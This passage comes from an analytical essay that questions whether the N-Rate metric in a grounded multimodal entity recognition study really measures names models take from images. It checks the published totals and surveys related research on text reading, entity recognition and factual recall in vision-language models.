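From the first row to the last, better prompting reduced the number of names absent from the sentence by 1,131, removing most of them, but the number of other errors rose slightly. Even with examples, the model made one of these other errors for every correct answer.

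GLM-4.5V followed a different pattern. Chain of thought raised its precision by almost 11 percentage points, mostly by reducing errors that N-Rate doesn't count. Adding examples then lowered N-Rate from 24.3% to 13.8%, but precision fell slightly, from 53.7% to 53.1%, so other errors must have increased from about 22% to 33% of the reported entities. N-Rate can therefore drop sharply without a model's list of entities becoming more accurate overall.

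### Whether the totals agree

Dividing N-Count by N-Rate gives the number of entities a model reported. This number can also be calculated from recall and precision, as shown above. If both sets of figures describe the same outputs, the two results should agree except for rounding.

| Model | Method | Total from N-Count and N-Rate | Total from recall and precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
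| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Direct prompting | 4,699 | 4,723 | −1% |
| | Chain of thought | 3,910 | 3,786 | +3% |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 4,155 | 4,026 | +3% |
| GLM-4.5V | Direct prompting | 3,338 | 3,424 | −3% |
| | Chain of thought | 3,374 | 3,130 | +8% |
| | Chain of thought and three examples | 3,362 | 3,271 | +3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chain of thought and three examples | 2,750 | 5,197 | −47% |
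| MimoVL-7B | Chain of thought and three examples | 2,621 | 3,617 | −28% |

For the two larger models, the totals roughly agree, which supports reading N-Rate as a pooled rate over the 1,500 test posts. Rounding can explain differences of only about 1%, but the differences reach 8%. Ma and colleagues may also have calculated the two sets of figures from separate runs, or treated badly formatted answers differently.

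The rows for MCR are also compatible with the scores, although this is a weak test because the N-Rates are rounded to 0.1% and 0.2%. Judging by its recall and precision, each trained model reported about 2,550 entities. Three absent names out of 2,550 is 0.12%, and five is 0.20%, which match the published rates.

The totals for the two smaller models with examples clearly don't agree, and Ma and colleagues do not explain why. They scored each output on names and types, on names and locations, and on all three elements together. The number of reported entities has to be the same each time, and all three pairs of scores give about 5,190 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3,620 for MimoVL-7B, so a misprint in a single score does not explain the disagreement.

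There are several possible explanations:

- The smaller models may have repeated the same name many times within an answer. If precision counted every repetition and N-Rate counted each name once, the second total would be higher. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nearly half of all the reported names would have to be repetitions.
- The figures may come from different runs or prompts. The difference between the runs would have to be large, since one total for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is almost twice the other.
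- N-Rate may be an average over posts for these rows. N-Count divided by N-Rate would then not be a total at all. But the close agreement for Qwen2.5-VL-72B suggests pooling, and there is no obvious reason to have changed the method between rows.

The published numbers are not enough to tell which of these is right, and the difference is large. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 5,197 entities and its N-Count of 363 is correct, its N-Rate was 7.0% instead of the published 13.2%. If the published rate is correct for the same number of entities, the count should be about 686. The same calculation for MimoVL-7B gives either a rate of 17.6% instead of the published 24.3%, or a count of about 879 instead of the published 637.

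The drop after MCR is very large in all these cases, but the comparison between the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL is less certain. By the published rates, the 7-billion-parameter model reported absent names more than twice as often as the 72-billion-parameter model (13.2% against 5.8%). If both counts are right and the totals are calculated from recall and precision, the rates are 7.0% and 6.0%, and the larger model is only slightly better.

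## Whether a name missing from the sentence came from the image

Ma and colleagues treat a high N-Rate as evidence of visual bias. They write that their figures "empirically confirm the severity and prevalence of modality bias", but the figures only show that some reported names are missing from the sentence. A missing name is an image-only entity that the model took from the picture if three things are true:

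1. The sentence does not mention the entity in any form.
2. The model got the name from the picture and would not have reported it otherwise.
3. The picture shows the entity.

In the Van Gaal post, the first and third conditions seem to hold, but the second is uncertain because a model could have named the club from the sentence alone. For other missing names, any of the three can fail.

### Names that the sentence mentions in another form

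The matching rule determines whether N-Count includes a name that the model wrote differently from how it appears in the sentence. Exact matching requires the same characters. Normalised matching ignores capitals, punctuation and spaces. Alias matching also accepts other names listed for the same entity.

| In the sentence | Reported name | Exact | Normalised | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Van Gaal | Louis van Gaal | Absent | Present | Present |
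| McDonald 's | McDonald's | Absent | Present | Present |
| #ManchesterUnited | Manchester United | Absent | Present | Present |
| @ManUtd | Manchester United | Absent | Absent | Present |
| LOTR | Lord of the Rings | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Spurs | Tottenham Hotspur | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Joceyln Angloma | Jocelyn Angloma | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| his squad | Manchester United | Absent | Absent | Absent |

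The name is really missing only in the last row. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) quote the news sentence containing the footballer's misspelled name in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*. A list of aliases is unlikely to include every misspelling, so this case needs fuzzy matching, which treats two strings as a match if they are similar enough.

Such variants are common in social media posts. *Targetable Named Entity Recognition in Social Media* (2014) describes a system that looked up names in a list. It missed "LOTR", and it missed "Lego Film" because the list had "Lego Movie". Misses like these and one other kind of lookup failure made up 16.4% of the system's errors.

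Looser matching rules cause other mistakes. Fuzzy matching may accept "Iran" for "Iraq", and listing "United" as an alias of Manchester United will produce a false match in a post about United Airlines.

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) shows how much the matching rule can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts and supporting passages from scientific papers, and a program compared each passage with the paper's text. The program counted 7.74% of the passages as hallucinated when a match required 80% similarity, and 6.14% when it required 70%. Without the passages about tables and figures, the rates were 1.44% and 0.63%. The looser threshold therefore reduced the higher rate by about a fifth and the lower one by more than half. The choice of rule probably also matters more for Ma and colleagues' better prompts, which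 produced fewer names that were missing from the sentence.

The models' scores give some idea of how many names absent from the sentence could be gold names in another form. With direct prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed about 1,022 gold entities and reported 1,372 absent names. Even if it had reported every missed entity once under a different spelling, about 350 absent names would be left over. GLM-4.5V missed about 1,070 gold entities and reported 898 absent names, so from these totals alone, all 898 could be respellings. That is unlikely, because the model must have reported some of the missed entities with the right name but the wrong type.

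The changes between prompts are more informative. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B reasoned in writing, it reported 762 fewer names that were absent from the sentence but only about 12 more correct entities. Most of those 762 were probably extra names rather than respelled gold names, since copying the gold names instead of respelling them should have added many more correct entities. Adding three examples then removed another 369 absent names and added about 359 correct entities. This would be expected if the examples had taught the model to copy the sentence's wording, although the two numbers could be similar by coincidence.

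### Names from prior knowledge, the topic or the prompt

A model can also add names when there is no picture. Zhan and colleagues give the example sentence "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma", for which the output also lists Milan, Inter's home city, as an organisation. A model could produce "Milan" because it often appears near "Inter" in other texts.

Several studies of text-only entity recognition counted these errors. The table gives them as a share of wrong outputs, excluding entities the model failed to report.

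| Model and data | Method | Absent names | Wrong outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Chinese text | All types at once | 3 | 562 | 0.5% |
| | One type at a time | 36 | 489 | 7.4% |
| | One type at a time, with grammatical analysis and voting | 10 | 401 | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, biomedical abstracts | Questions in two stages | 2 | 488 | 0.4% |
| | Three other methods | 0 | 216 to 932 | 0% |
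| Llama 3.1 8B, English news | Fine-tuning | 0 | Not stated | 0% |

The Chinese results are from Xie, Li and colleagues' *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (2023), and the biomedical results are from *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025). The last row is from Zhan and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model copied out the whole sentence and put brackets around the entities, a format that gives a model little opportunity to add a name.

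For the two larger models that Ma and colleagues tested with direct prompting, the corresponding shares were 43% and 47%. This large gap is the best available evidence that pictures contributed to the high N-Rates, but the comparison mixes different models and different kinds of text. Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, so a copied name can fail a string test in fewer ways. Tweets also contain many more hashtags and odd spellings than edited news articles and scientific abstracts.

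The prompt also affects how many absent names a model reports. Xie and colleagues got twelve times as many from the same model when they asked for one entity type at a time. A question such as "Which locations are in this text?" may lead a model to name a location even if the text contains none.

*The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports a similar problem with court documents. LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, did very poorly on passages that did not contain the entities it had to extract. The study attributes such errors to the model's "eagerness to find an answer". It also tested whether the probabilities the model gave to its own words could identify wrong extractions, but no threshold worked because some correct answers had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high ones.

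Text-only rates are not always low. When Sampath and colleagues asked models to copy emotional phrases from a transcript, 16.3% of the phrases from Phi-4-mini and 15.2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B were not in the transcript, even after normalisation. Like N-Rate, these figures are shares of everything the models reported. Both are higher than the published 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning and examples. However, phrases are longer than names and easier to miscopy, and the rates were at most 5% with a different prompt.

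A model may also copy a name into its answer from a solved example in the prompt. This cannot explain the highest N-Counts, which came from direct prompting, because those prompts included no examples. For the other prompts, it would be easy to check whether each name missing from the sentence appears in one of the three examples.

### The same calculation for summaries

Researchers who work on text summarisation had a very similar measure before N-Rate. Nan and colleagues proposed it in 2021 under the name precision-source:

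precision-source = entities in the summary that are also in the source / all entities in the summary

If a summary names four entities and three of them are in the original article, precision-source is 75%. The remaining 25% is the share of entities that are absent from the source:

1 − precision-source = absent entities / all entities in the summary

This has the same form as N-Rate, with the article in place of the sentence and the summary in place of the model's list. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) uses precision-source to measure what it calls entity hallucination. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives the example of a news summary that mentions Hampshire when the article does not.

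The summariser was given no picture, so it could not have taken "Hampshire" from one. A high value of the formula therefore shows only that the model departed from the text, not whether it took a name from an image or added it for some other reason.

*Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of outputs that contain at least one entity missing from the input. The rule for matching entities has to suit the task. If a grammar corrector correctly changes "Joceyln" to "Jocelyn", an exact comparison counts the corrected name as hallucinated.

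### Names that the picture does not show

Ma and colleagues describe N-Count and N-Rate as measures of "image-only entity recall", meaning how often a model reports entities seen only in the image. But both figures also include names from misread pictures, as when a model mistakes a stranger for Lady Gaga. The model then makes two mistakes, misidentifying the person and listing the name. Better recognition would correct the name but leave N-Count unchanged.

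A picture can also show an entity without being the reason the model reported it. Suppose a Manchester United badge is visible in the Van Gaal post, but the model would have added the club from the sentence alone. Someone comparing the output with the picture would conclude that the name came from the badge.

### Errors from the picture that N-Count leaves out

N-Count can also underestimate visual bias, because it includes only names absent from the sentence. For example, a post might read "Had an apple at my desk" and include a picture of a laptop with the Apple logo. If the model lists Apple as an organisation because of the logo, the picture has caused an error, but N-Count excludes it because the word is in the sentence.

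Alias matching can hide such errors too. If a post about the San Antonio Spurs came with the picture of the Tottenham cake box, a model might report "Tottenham Hotspur". The name is a valid alias of "Spurs", so the program would count it as present, even though the model got the wrong club from the picture.

N-Count also misses wrong types, as with Rory Calhoun, and entities that a model leaves out because the picture does not show them.

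Text-only models also make many of these errors, so not all of them should be counted as visual bias. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, wrong entity types made up 38.2% of the fine-tuned Llama model's errors. Another 25.2% were words from the sentence that the annotators had not marked as part of any entity, such as "Super 12", a rugby competition. Working out how many of these errors an image causes requires counting how many the same model makes without it.

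### Removing or changing the picture

The most direct test is to give the model the same posts and instructions with and without the pictures. There are three versions:

- **No image.** The model gets only the sentence. Any absent name that it still reports must come from another source.
- **Blank image.** The model gets a plain grey or white picture. The prompt keeps its usual form, and the instruction still refers to a picture that exists.
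- **Swapped image.** The model gets the picture from another post. If the picture supplies names, the old ones should disappear and names from the new picture should sometimes appear.

If the image is removed, an instruction to locate entities "in the paired image" makes little sense, and a model may refuse or invent a picture. A blank image avoids this, but it is unlike the pictures in ordinary posts. A swapped image is more natural and allows a clearer prediction. If the Van Gaal sentence comes with a picture of a Chelsea badge, a model that reports Chelsea has probably used the picture, while one that reports Manchester United has probably used what it learned about Van Gaal in training.

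Outputs with and without the pictures should be compared name by name, because totals can mislead. If a model reports 1,372 absent names with the pictures and 900 without them, the difference is 472, but the pictures may have added 700 names and suppressed 228 others. Outputs can also vary by chance, so running the original prompts twice helps show how many names change for that reason alone.

Some names will depend on both the image and the sentence. A model may be unable to identify Manchester United from a blurred red badge alone or from the name Van Gaal alone, but able to do so from the two together. Manchester United then disappears from the output when the image is removed, so the image contributed to the answer, but the sentence did too.

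*Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) is a precedent for testing multimodal models on text alone. It had them extract entities from historical documents, using only a transcription in some runs and only an image of the page in others.

Ma and colleagues do not report N-Rate for runs without images, with blank images or with swapped images. Their picture-only test in the Kevin Durant example concerns textual bias. They also tested their trained models on MNER-MI, a dataset of posts with several pictures each. They expected more visual bias there because the pictures have little to do with the text. For that dataset they report precision, recall and F1, which do not show where a wrong name came from.

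### Separating the picture, the text and prior knowledge

*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to test which source a model relies on when it answers questions about a picture. They built 300 samples in which the picture, the accompanying text and general knowledge each point to a different answer. For instance, the picture might show a drone with eight propellers and the text might mention six, while an ordinary drone has four. The model has to choose between 4, 6 and 8.

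Each model first had to pass two checks on a sample. It had to answer correctly when all three sources agreed, and give the usual answer to a general question asked without a picture. The second check matters because a model that does not know how many propellers drones usually have cannot be relying on that knowledge when it answers "four". Between 93.7% and 98.0% of the samples passed, depending on the model.

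Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models. These four show the range of results:

| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the text | Followed prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.2% | 8.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All 11 models answered from prior knowledge more often than from the misleading text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Ma and colleagues also tested, answered from prior knowledge more than half the time, although both of its inputs contradicted that answer.

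A design flaw may have inflated these figures. The answer from prior knowledge was always option A, while the answers from the picture and the text alternated between B and C. Option A was also the right answer in both preliminary checks, so a model that always chose A would pass every check and appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. Language models sometimes choose one option letter more often regardless of its content, and part of the last column may reflect that bias.

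The benchmark also differs from GMNER because its correct answers come from the picture and Lu and colleagues chose its samples to create conflicts. Its percentages therefore don't measure how many absent names in Ma and colleagues' results came from prior knowledge, but they do weaken the assumption that a name missing from the text came from the picture.

Lu and colleagues looked at the probabilities each model gave to the three options as well as its final choice. Researchers could do the same for names. If adding the picture raised the probability of "Manchester United" from 30% to 60%, the picture would have contributed even though the model might have reported the club without it.

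### Checking a sample by hand

Inspecting every test image may be impractical, but a random sample of the names missing from the sentences would be enough for an estimate. For each name, a person could check whether the sentence mentions the entity in another form and whether the image shows it. Running the model without the image would show whether it still reports the name. One could call the name image-driven if it disappears without the image and the sentence does not mention the entity. The person's check of the image would then distinguish entities that appear only in the image from misread faces and logos.

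Suppose that 120 of 200 sampled names, or 60%, turn out to be image-driven. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of size n is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points, so the true share would probably be between 53% and 67%. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B with direct prompting, that would mean between 730 and 916 of the 1,372 absent names came from the image. Its N-Rate of 29.2% would correspond to an image-driven rate of between 15.5% and 19.5%.

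The margin would be slightly smaller, about 6 points, because 200 names are a sizeable part of 1,372. With reasoning and examples, the same model reported only 241 absent names, so one could check them all. The calculation also assumes that the sampled names are independent, but several names from one post may come from the same misread picture. Sampling at most one name per post would be safer.

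Ma and colleagues report no such check, and their chosen examples of visual bias cannot show how common the error is.

### Using a model as the judge

A multimodal model could do some of these checks, especially the check on whether the picture shows the entity. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do a similar task. People labeled about 104,000 sentences from machine-written picture captions as correct or incorrect. Other models then scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the picture.

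The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random correct sentence a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing gets 50%, and a perfect judge gets 100%.

| Judge | Average | ShareGPT4V captions | GPT-4o captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.5 | 73.6 | 66.1 | 52.9 |
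| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 75.8 | 58.2 | 58.9 |

The judges were much better at finding errors by ShareGPT4V, an older captioning model, than errors by Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. Judges also had trouble with their own errors. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had almost the same average, but GPT-4o did clearly worse on its own captions. It would therefore be unwise to have Qwen2.5-VL check the names in its own reports. The judges also gave higher scores to sentences early in a caption, whether or not they were correct.

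Newer models may be better judges than these. Judging a name also differs from judging a whole sentence, because a club badge may be easy to verify but an unfamiliar face may be impossible. Saito and colleagues found that averaging two models' scores usually improved the results, and that keeping only the highest-scoring fifth of GPT-4o's sentences reduced the share of incorrect ones to 5.0%. For names missing from the sentence, two models could judge the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

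## How a model gets a name out of an image

To report an image-only entity, a model first has to get a name from the picture. It can do this in three ways:

- reading text in the picture, such as the club's name on the Spurs cake box
- recognising a face, logo or landmark, as when a model identified Kevin Durant
- inferring the name from a clue, such as a stadium that belongs to one particular university

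These often work together. A model that cannot read the letters on the cake box may still get the name from the club's logo.

### Reading text in the picture

A model can read an entity's name from an image, such as a small shop's name on a sign, even if the entity never appeared in its training data. But language models also strongly favor likely words, so they can report a more likely word instead of the one written.

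In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (NeurIPS 2025), Shu, Lin and colleagues edited the words on signs, changing "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", but models still answered with the original words. Models also produced sensible words, such as "Berlin", that were not in the picture. Shu and colleagues call these errors semantic hallucinations.

One test of reading text in images has 1,740 samples, including many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People reached an F1 of 96.8 on it, compared with 45.3 for GPT-4o and 48.3 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. These samples are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often models misread ordinary signs. The same Qwen model scored 79.1 on TextVQA, where most of the text is clear and meaningful.

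To find out where the errors arise, Shu and colleagues compared the layers of the language model. Each layer updates the vectors that it receives from the layer below, and researchers can convert the vectors from any layer into probabilities for the next token. At the first wrong token in an answer, Shu and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer favoured it:

hallucination tendency = P(wrong token) / (P(wrong token) + P(correct token))

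If a layer gives the wrong token a probability of 30% and the correct one 10%, its tendency is 0.75. The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. For each layer, they calculated what share of the attention among image tokens went to the region containing the text.

Layers with more attention on the text region had a lower hallucination tendency. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals −1 if they are exactly opposite, was between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three datasets. Both attention and hallucination tendency could depend on how deep a layer is, so the correlation does not prove that attention prevents the errors.

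An intervention provides somewhat better evidence. Shu and colleagues mixed the output of the layer with the most attention on the text into the final layer's output, with a weight of 0.1. On their test, this raised the Qwen model's score from 48.3 to 53.8 and Mini-Monkey's from 46.5 to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which was worse at reading to begin with, improved by only 0.6 points. Prompting Mini-Monkey to look at the text regions before answering raised its score by only 0.3 points.

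Strong expectations probably help a model read familiar names but make it more likely to misread unusual ones. It may correctly complete a half-hidden "Manchester United" but change a rare surname on a shirt to a more common one.

### Recognising a face, logo or landmark

If the name isn't written in the image, the model must have learned which name goes with that appearance. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests only this ability, with entities ranging from common to rare. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* lists scores from early 2026 for three models that newer ones have since replaced: 47.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% for GPT-5.2. Models did relatively well on brands and sports, and much worse on nature and culture.

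Models have particular trouble naming recent entities. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) tested 15 models on up-to-date visual knowledge and reports that those without a search tool did little better than chance. Further training taught models some new entities, but rotating or flipping the image could make the models fail again.

A model that does not recognise an entity often gives another name instead. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked Pixtral-12B, a model from the French company Mistral, to name the main entity in pictures from Wikipedia. It failed on about 24% of them. The researchers inspected 100 of the failures and found four types:

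| Type of failure | Expected name | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | FotoArtFestival | 6 Foto Art Festival |
| Confusion with a similar entity | SS Monterey | RMS Mauretania |
| Imprecision | City Point, Wisconsin | Jackson County |
| Completely off target | Grand Palace Hotel | European Union |

They give no counts. They write that paraphrases and imprecise answers were the most common, but also that paraphrases were infrequent overall. Off-target answers were rare.

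If a model listed any of these answers in GMNER and the sentence did not contain it, N-Count would go up by one, but the four cases have different causes. The paraphrase refers to the right festival. The ship named is not the one in the picture. The European Union answer came from an EU flag on the hotel, which the model recognised correctly. The answer was wrong only because the question was about the hotel, and in GMNER the European Union would be a genuine image-only entity.

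### Inferring a name from a clue

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how models reason from an image to a name. In one example, the image shows a campus with red-brick buildings and a white domed stadium. A model that described the general scene answered University of Northern Iowa. Reasoning that identified the stadium as the Carrier Dome led to the correct answer, Syracuse University. Similarly, a painting of two bearded men was named "The Two Doctors" until a model's reasoning picked out the keys, a traditional attribute of Saint Peter.

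They then tested whether such clues cause the correct answer. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so that it must have had the necessary knowledge. They took one of the failed attempts, inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning, and let the model continue from there. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with inserting nothing, averaged over four models from 2026:

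| Inserted sentence | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

Min and colleagues kept only strong clues, those from which another language model could name the entity without seeing the picture. The experiment therefore shows that a distinctive clue helps once the model has put it into words, but it does not measure how often models find such clues by themselves.

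This kind of inference fails when a detail fits several entities. Many universities have brick buildings and lawns, and many football clubs have red badges. The sentence in a social media post can provide the missing information, as with Van Gaal and the blurred red badge.

These models also got factual questions about pictures wrong mainly because they failed to name the entity. In tests by Min and colleagues, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misrecognising the entity, and the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly once the question included the name.

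Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, got a different result with four older models. On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognise the entity in only 9.2% to 22.7% of cases. More often, they lacked the fact needed to answer. But Vo and colleagues used an easier test of recognition, in which a model had to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this Mukden Palace?", saying yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. The test by Min and colleagues is closer to the real task for image-only entities, because the model has to come up with the name.

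### Recalling facts from a picture

A model may recognise an entity in an image and still fail to use what it has learned about that entity. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven vision-language models (VLMs) from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4 families. They collected pictures of everyday objects, foods and landmarks, and wrote two versions of each question. One named the entity, as in "In what year was Stonehenge legally protected?", and the other referred to "the landmark in the image".

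They combined the two versions with either the real picture or an uninformative one, such as random pixels:

| Picture | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Names the entity | Keep only questions that the model can answer |
| Uninformative | Refers to the image | Remove questions that the model can guess |
| Uninformative | Names the entity | Measure recall from the written name |
| Real | Refers to the image | Measure recall from the picture |

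They also removed every question where the model could not identify the object in the picture, so the remaining errors should not come from missing knowledge or failed recognition.

On average, the models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly when given the written name, but only 42.05% when given the picture. Part of the test used arithmetic instead of stored facts. The models solved 98.66% of sums such as "5 + 17" when they were written as text, but only 31.28% when the 5 was a picture of a handwritten digit.

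Ashok and colleagues call this a linking failure, meaning the model does not connect its representation of the picture with its knowledge of the entity. They looked for signs of this inside one LLaVA model. When the model answered correctly, the answer usually began to gain probability in earlier layers. When it failed, its internal vectors were less similar to those it produced when given both the picture and the name. These are correlations, and Ashok and colleagues do not identify which part of the models' design or training causes the problem.

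### Why recognition can come too late

Venhoff and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Earlier research had found that MLPs in the early layers retrieve facts about an entity from the tokens of its name. For a question about which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, the process is roughly this:

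1. The tokens of the glacier's name enter the first layer.
2. MLPs in the early layers add associated facts, including Argentina.
3. In the middle and late layers, the last token of the prompt picks up the fact that answers the question.

If a LLaVA model gets a picture of the glacier instead, the image vectors that enter the first layer are unlike those of any word. The model identifies the glacier only in the middle or late layers. By then, the information has passed the early MLPs and cannot return to them while the model is computing the same token. Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem because the model has to identify the entity before it can retrieve the fact.

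They first measured how much accuracy 14 models lost when they got a picture instead of a name. For models built on a text-only language model, they gave the name to that original model. As in the study by Ashok and colleagues, they discarded pictures whose entity the model could not name, and continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of them, with and without written reasoning:

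| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

They then estimated how much each layer of five models contributed to a correct answer by adding noise to the name or the picture. With a written name, both the early and the middle-to-late layers contributed. With a picture, the three LLaVA models used only the later layers, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

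A second experiment tested at which layers the models' vectors can be used to identify the object. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the vectors which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the first layers in Gemma and Qwen. The objects were general categories, so the result may not hold exactly for particular people or clubs.

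The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on the LLaVA models. For each model, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly when given the name and the LLaVA model had answered incorrectly when given the picture. They copied the output of the early MLPs from the language model into the LLaVA model, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%, so the choice of position accounts for only about half of the improvement. Moving the LLaVA model's own later vectors back to earlier layers corrected 13%.

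Written reasoning is another way to avoid the problem, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers can process the name like any other name in text. This fits the large gains for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse.

Late recognition probably doesn't explain much about Qwen2.5-VL, the family with the most detailed N-Rate figures, since its 7-billion-parameter model scored only two points lower with pictures than with names, and the larger one scored higher. But Vo and colleagues found that in at least 14.4% of the questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, each of their four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised the entity but recalled the fact only after seeing the name. The two results are compatible because Venhoff and colleagues compared total scores, in which questions that a model answers only from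 the picture can offset those it answers only from the name.

To list an entity seen only in the image, a model usually needs only its name. The models in both studies of factual recall had already named the entities correctly, so a LLaVA model may well report Manchester United from a badge even if it cannot recall who managed the club. The two-hop problem matters more for names one step further away, such as the club's league. Written reasoning could make those names easier to reach too. But in the tests by Ma and colleagues, prompts with reasoning led to fewer absent names, so any such effect must have been smaller than the benefits of reasoning.

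### Which image-only entities a model is likely to report

If a model can report only what it can name, image-only reports should cluster on famous faces, well-known logos and legible text. An unknown person in the background should rarely produce a report unless the model mistakes them for someone famous. Brands and sports should also be overrepresented, because recognition was relatively good in those categories.

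Better recognition could therefore make the error more common. As a rough model:

share of image-only entities reported = share recognised × share of recognised entities that the model lists

Suppose a model recognises 30% of the image-only entities in a set of posts and wrongly lists 20% of those it recognises. It then reports 6% of all the image-only entities. If recognition improves to 60% and nothing else changes, it reports 12%. To stay at 6%, it would have to list only 10% of the entities it recognises, either by tracking more accurately which names came from the sentence or by following the instruction more closely.

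Both predictions are inferences, and no study appears to have tested them. Ma and colleagues do not sort the absent names by whether they came from faces, logos or text, and the recognition studies did not ask models to ignore what they recognised. The published N-Rates for Qwen2.5-VL do not increase with model size, although the larger model probably recognises more entities. But larger models also tend to follow instructions better, and the figures for the smaller model are inconsistent.

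A cleaner test would be to improve a model's recognition without changing its other abilities. Min and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to look for distinctive clues, using only questions about what a picture shows. Its average score on three naming benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 37.7%. Running GMNER on the model before and after this training would show whether N-Count also rises, but the test would need many posts because the gain in recognition was so small.

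## How a model keeps track of whether content came from the image or the text

A model that recognises Manchester United in a picture also has to keep track of whether the name came from the picture or the sentence. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call this ability source-modality monitoring. A modality is a type of input, such as image or text.

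The term "source monitoring" comes from the psychology of memory. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a framework for how people work out where their memories come from. According to *Monitoring what is real*, the framework holds that memories are not labelled with their source, so people infer it from other features. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio, not TV.

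People can also remember something without remembering its source. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) explains that recognising an item takes less complete information than identifying its source. Mistakes about the source are more common when two sources overlap. In the experiments in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events* (Henkel, Franklin and Johnson, 2000), people were more likely to falsely remember seeing an event if they had both heard it and imagined seeing it than if they had done only one.

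The comparison with models is loose, because a person has to rely on memory, while a model still has the whole sentence and the picture in its context as it writes. Many models also get explicit labels marking where the picture begins and ends.

### Measuring selectivity

Hua and colleagues gave models a photo with a caption that described a different scene. They then asked about either the photo or the caption, for example "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" Since the scenes differ, the answer shows which source the model used.

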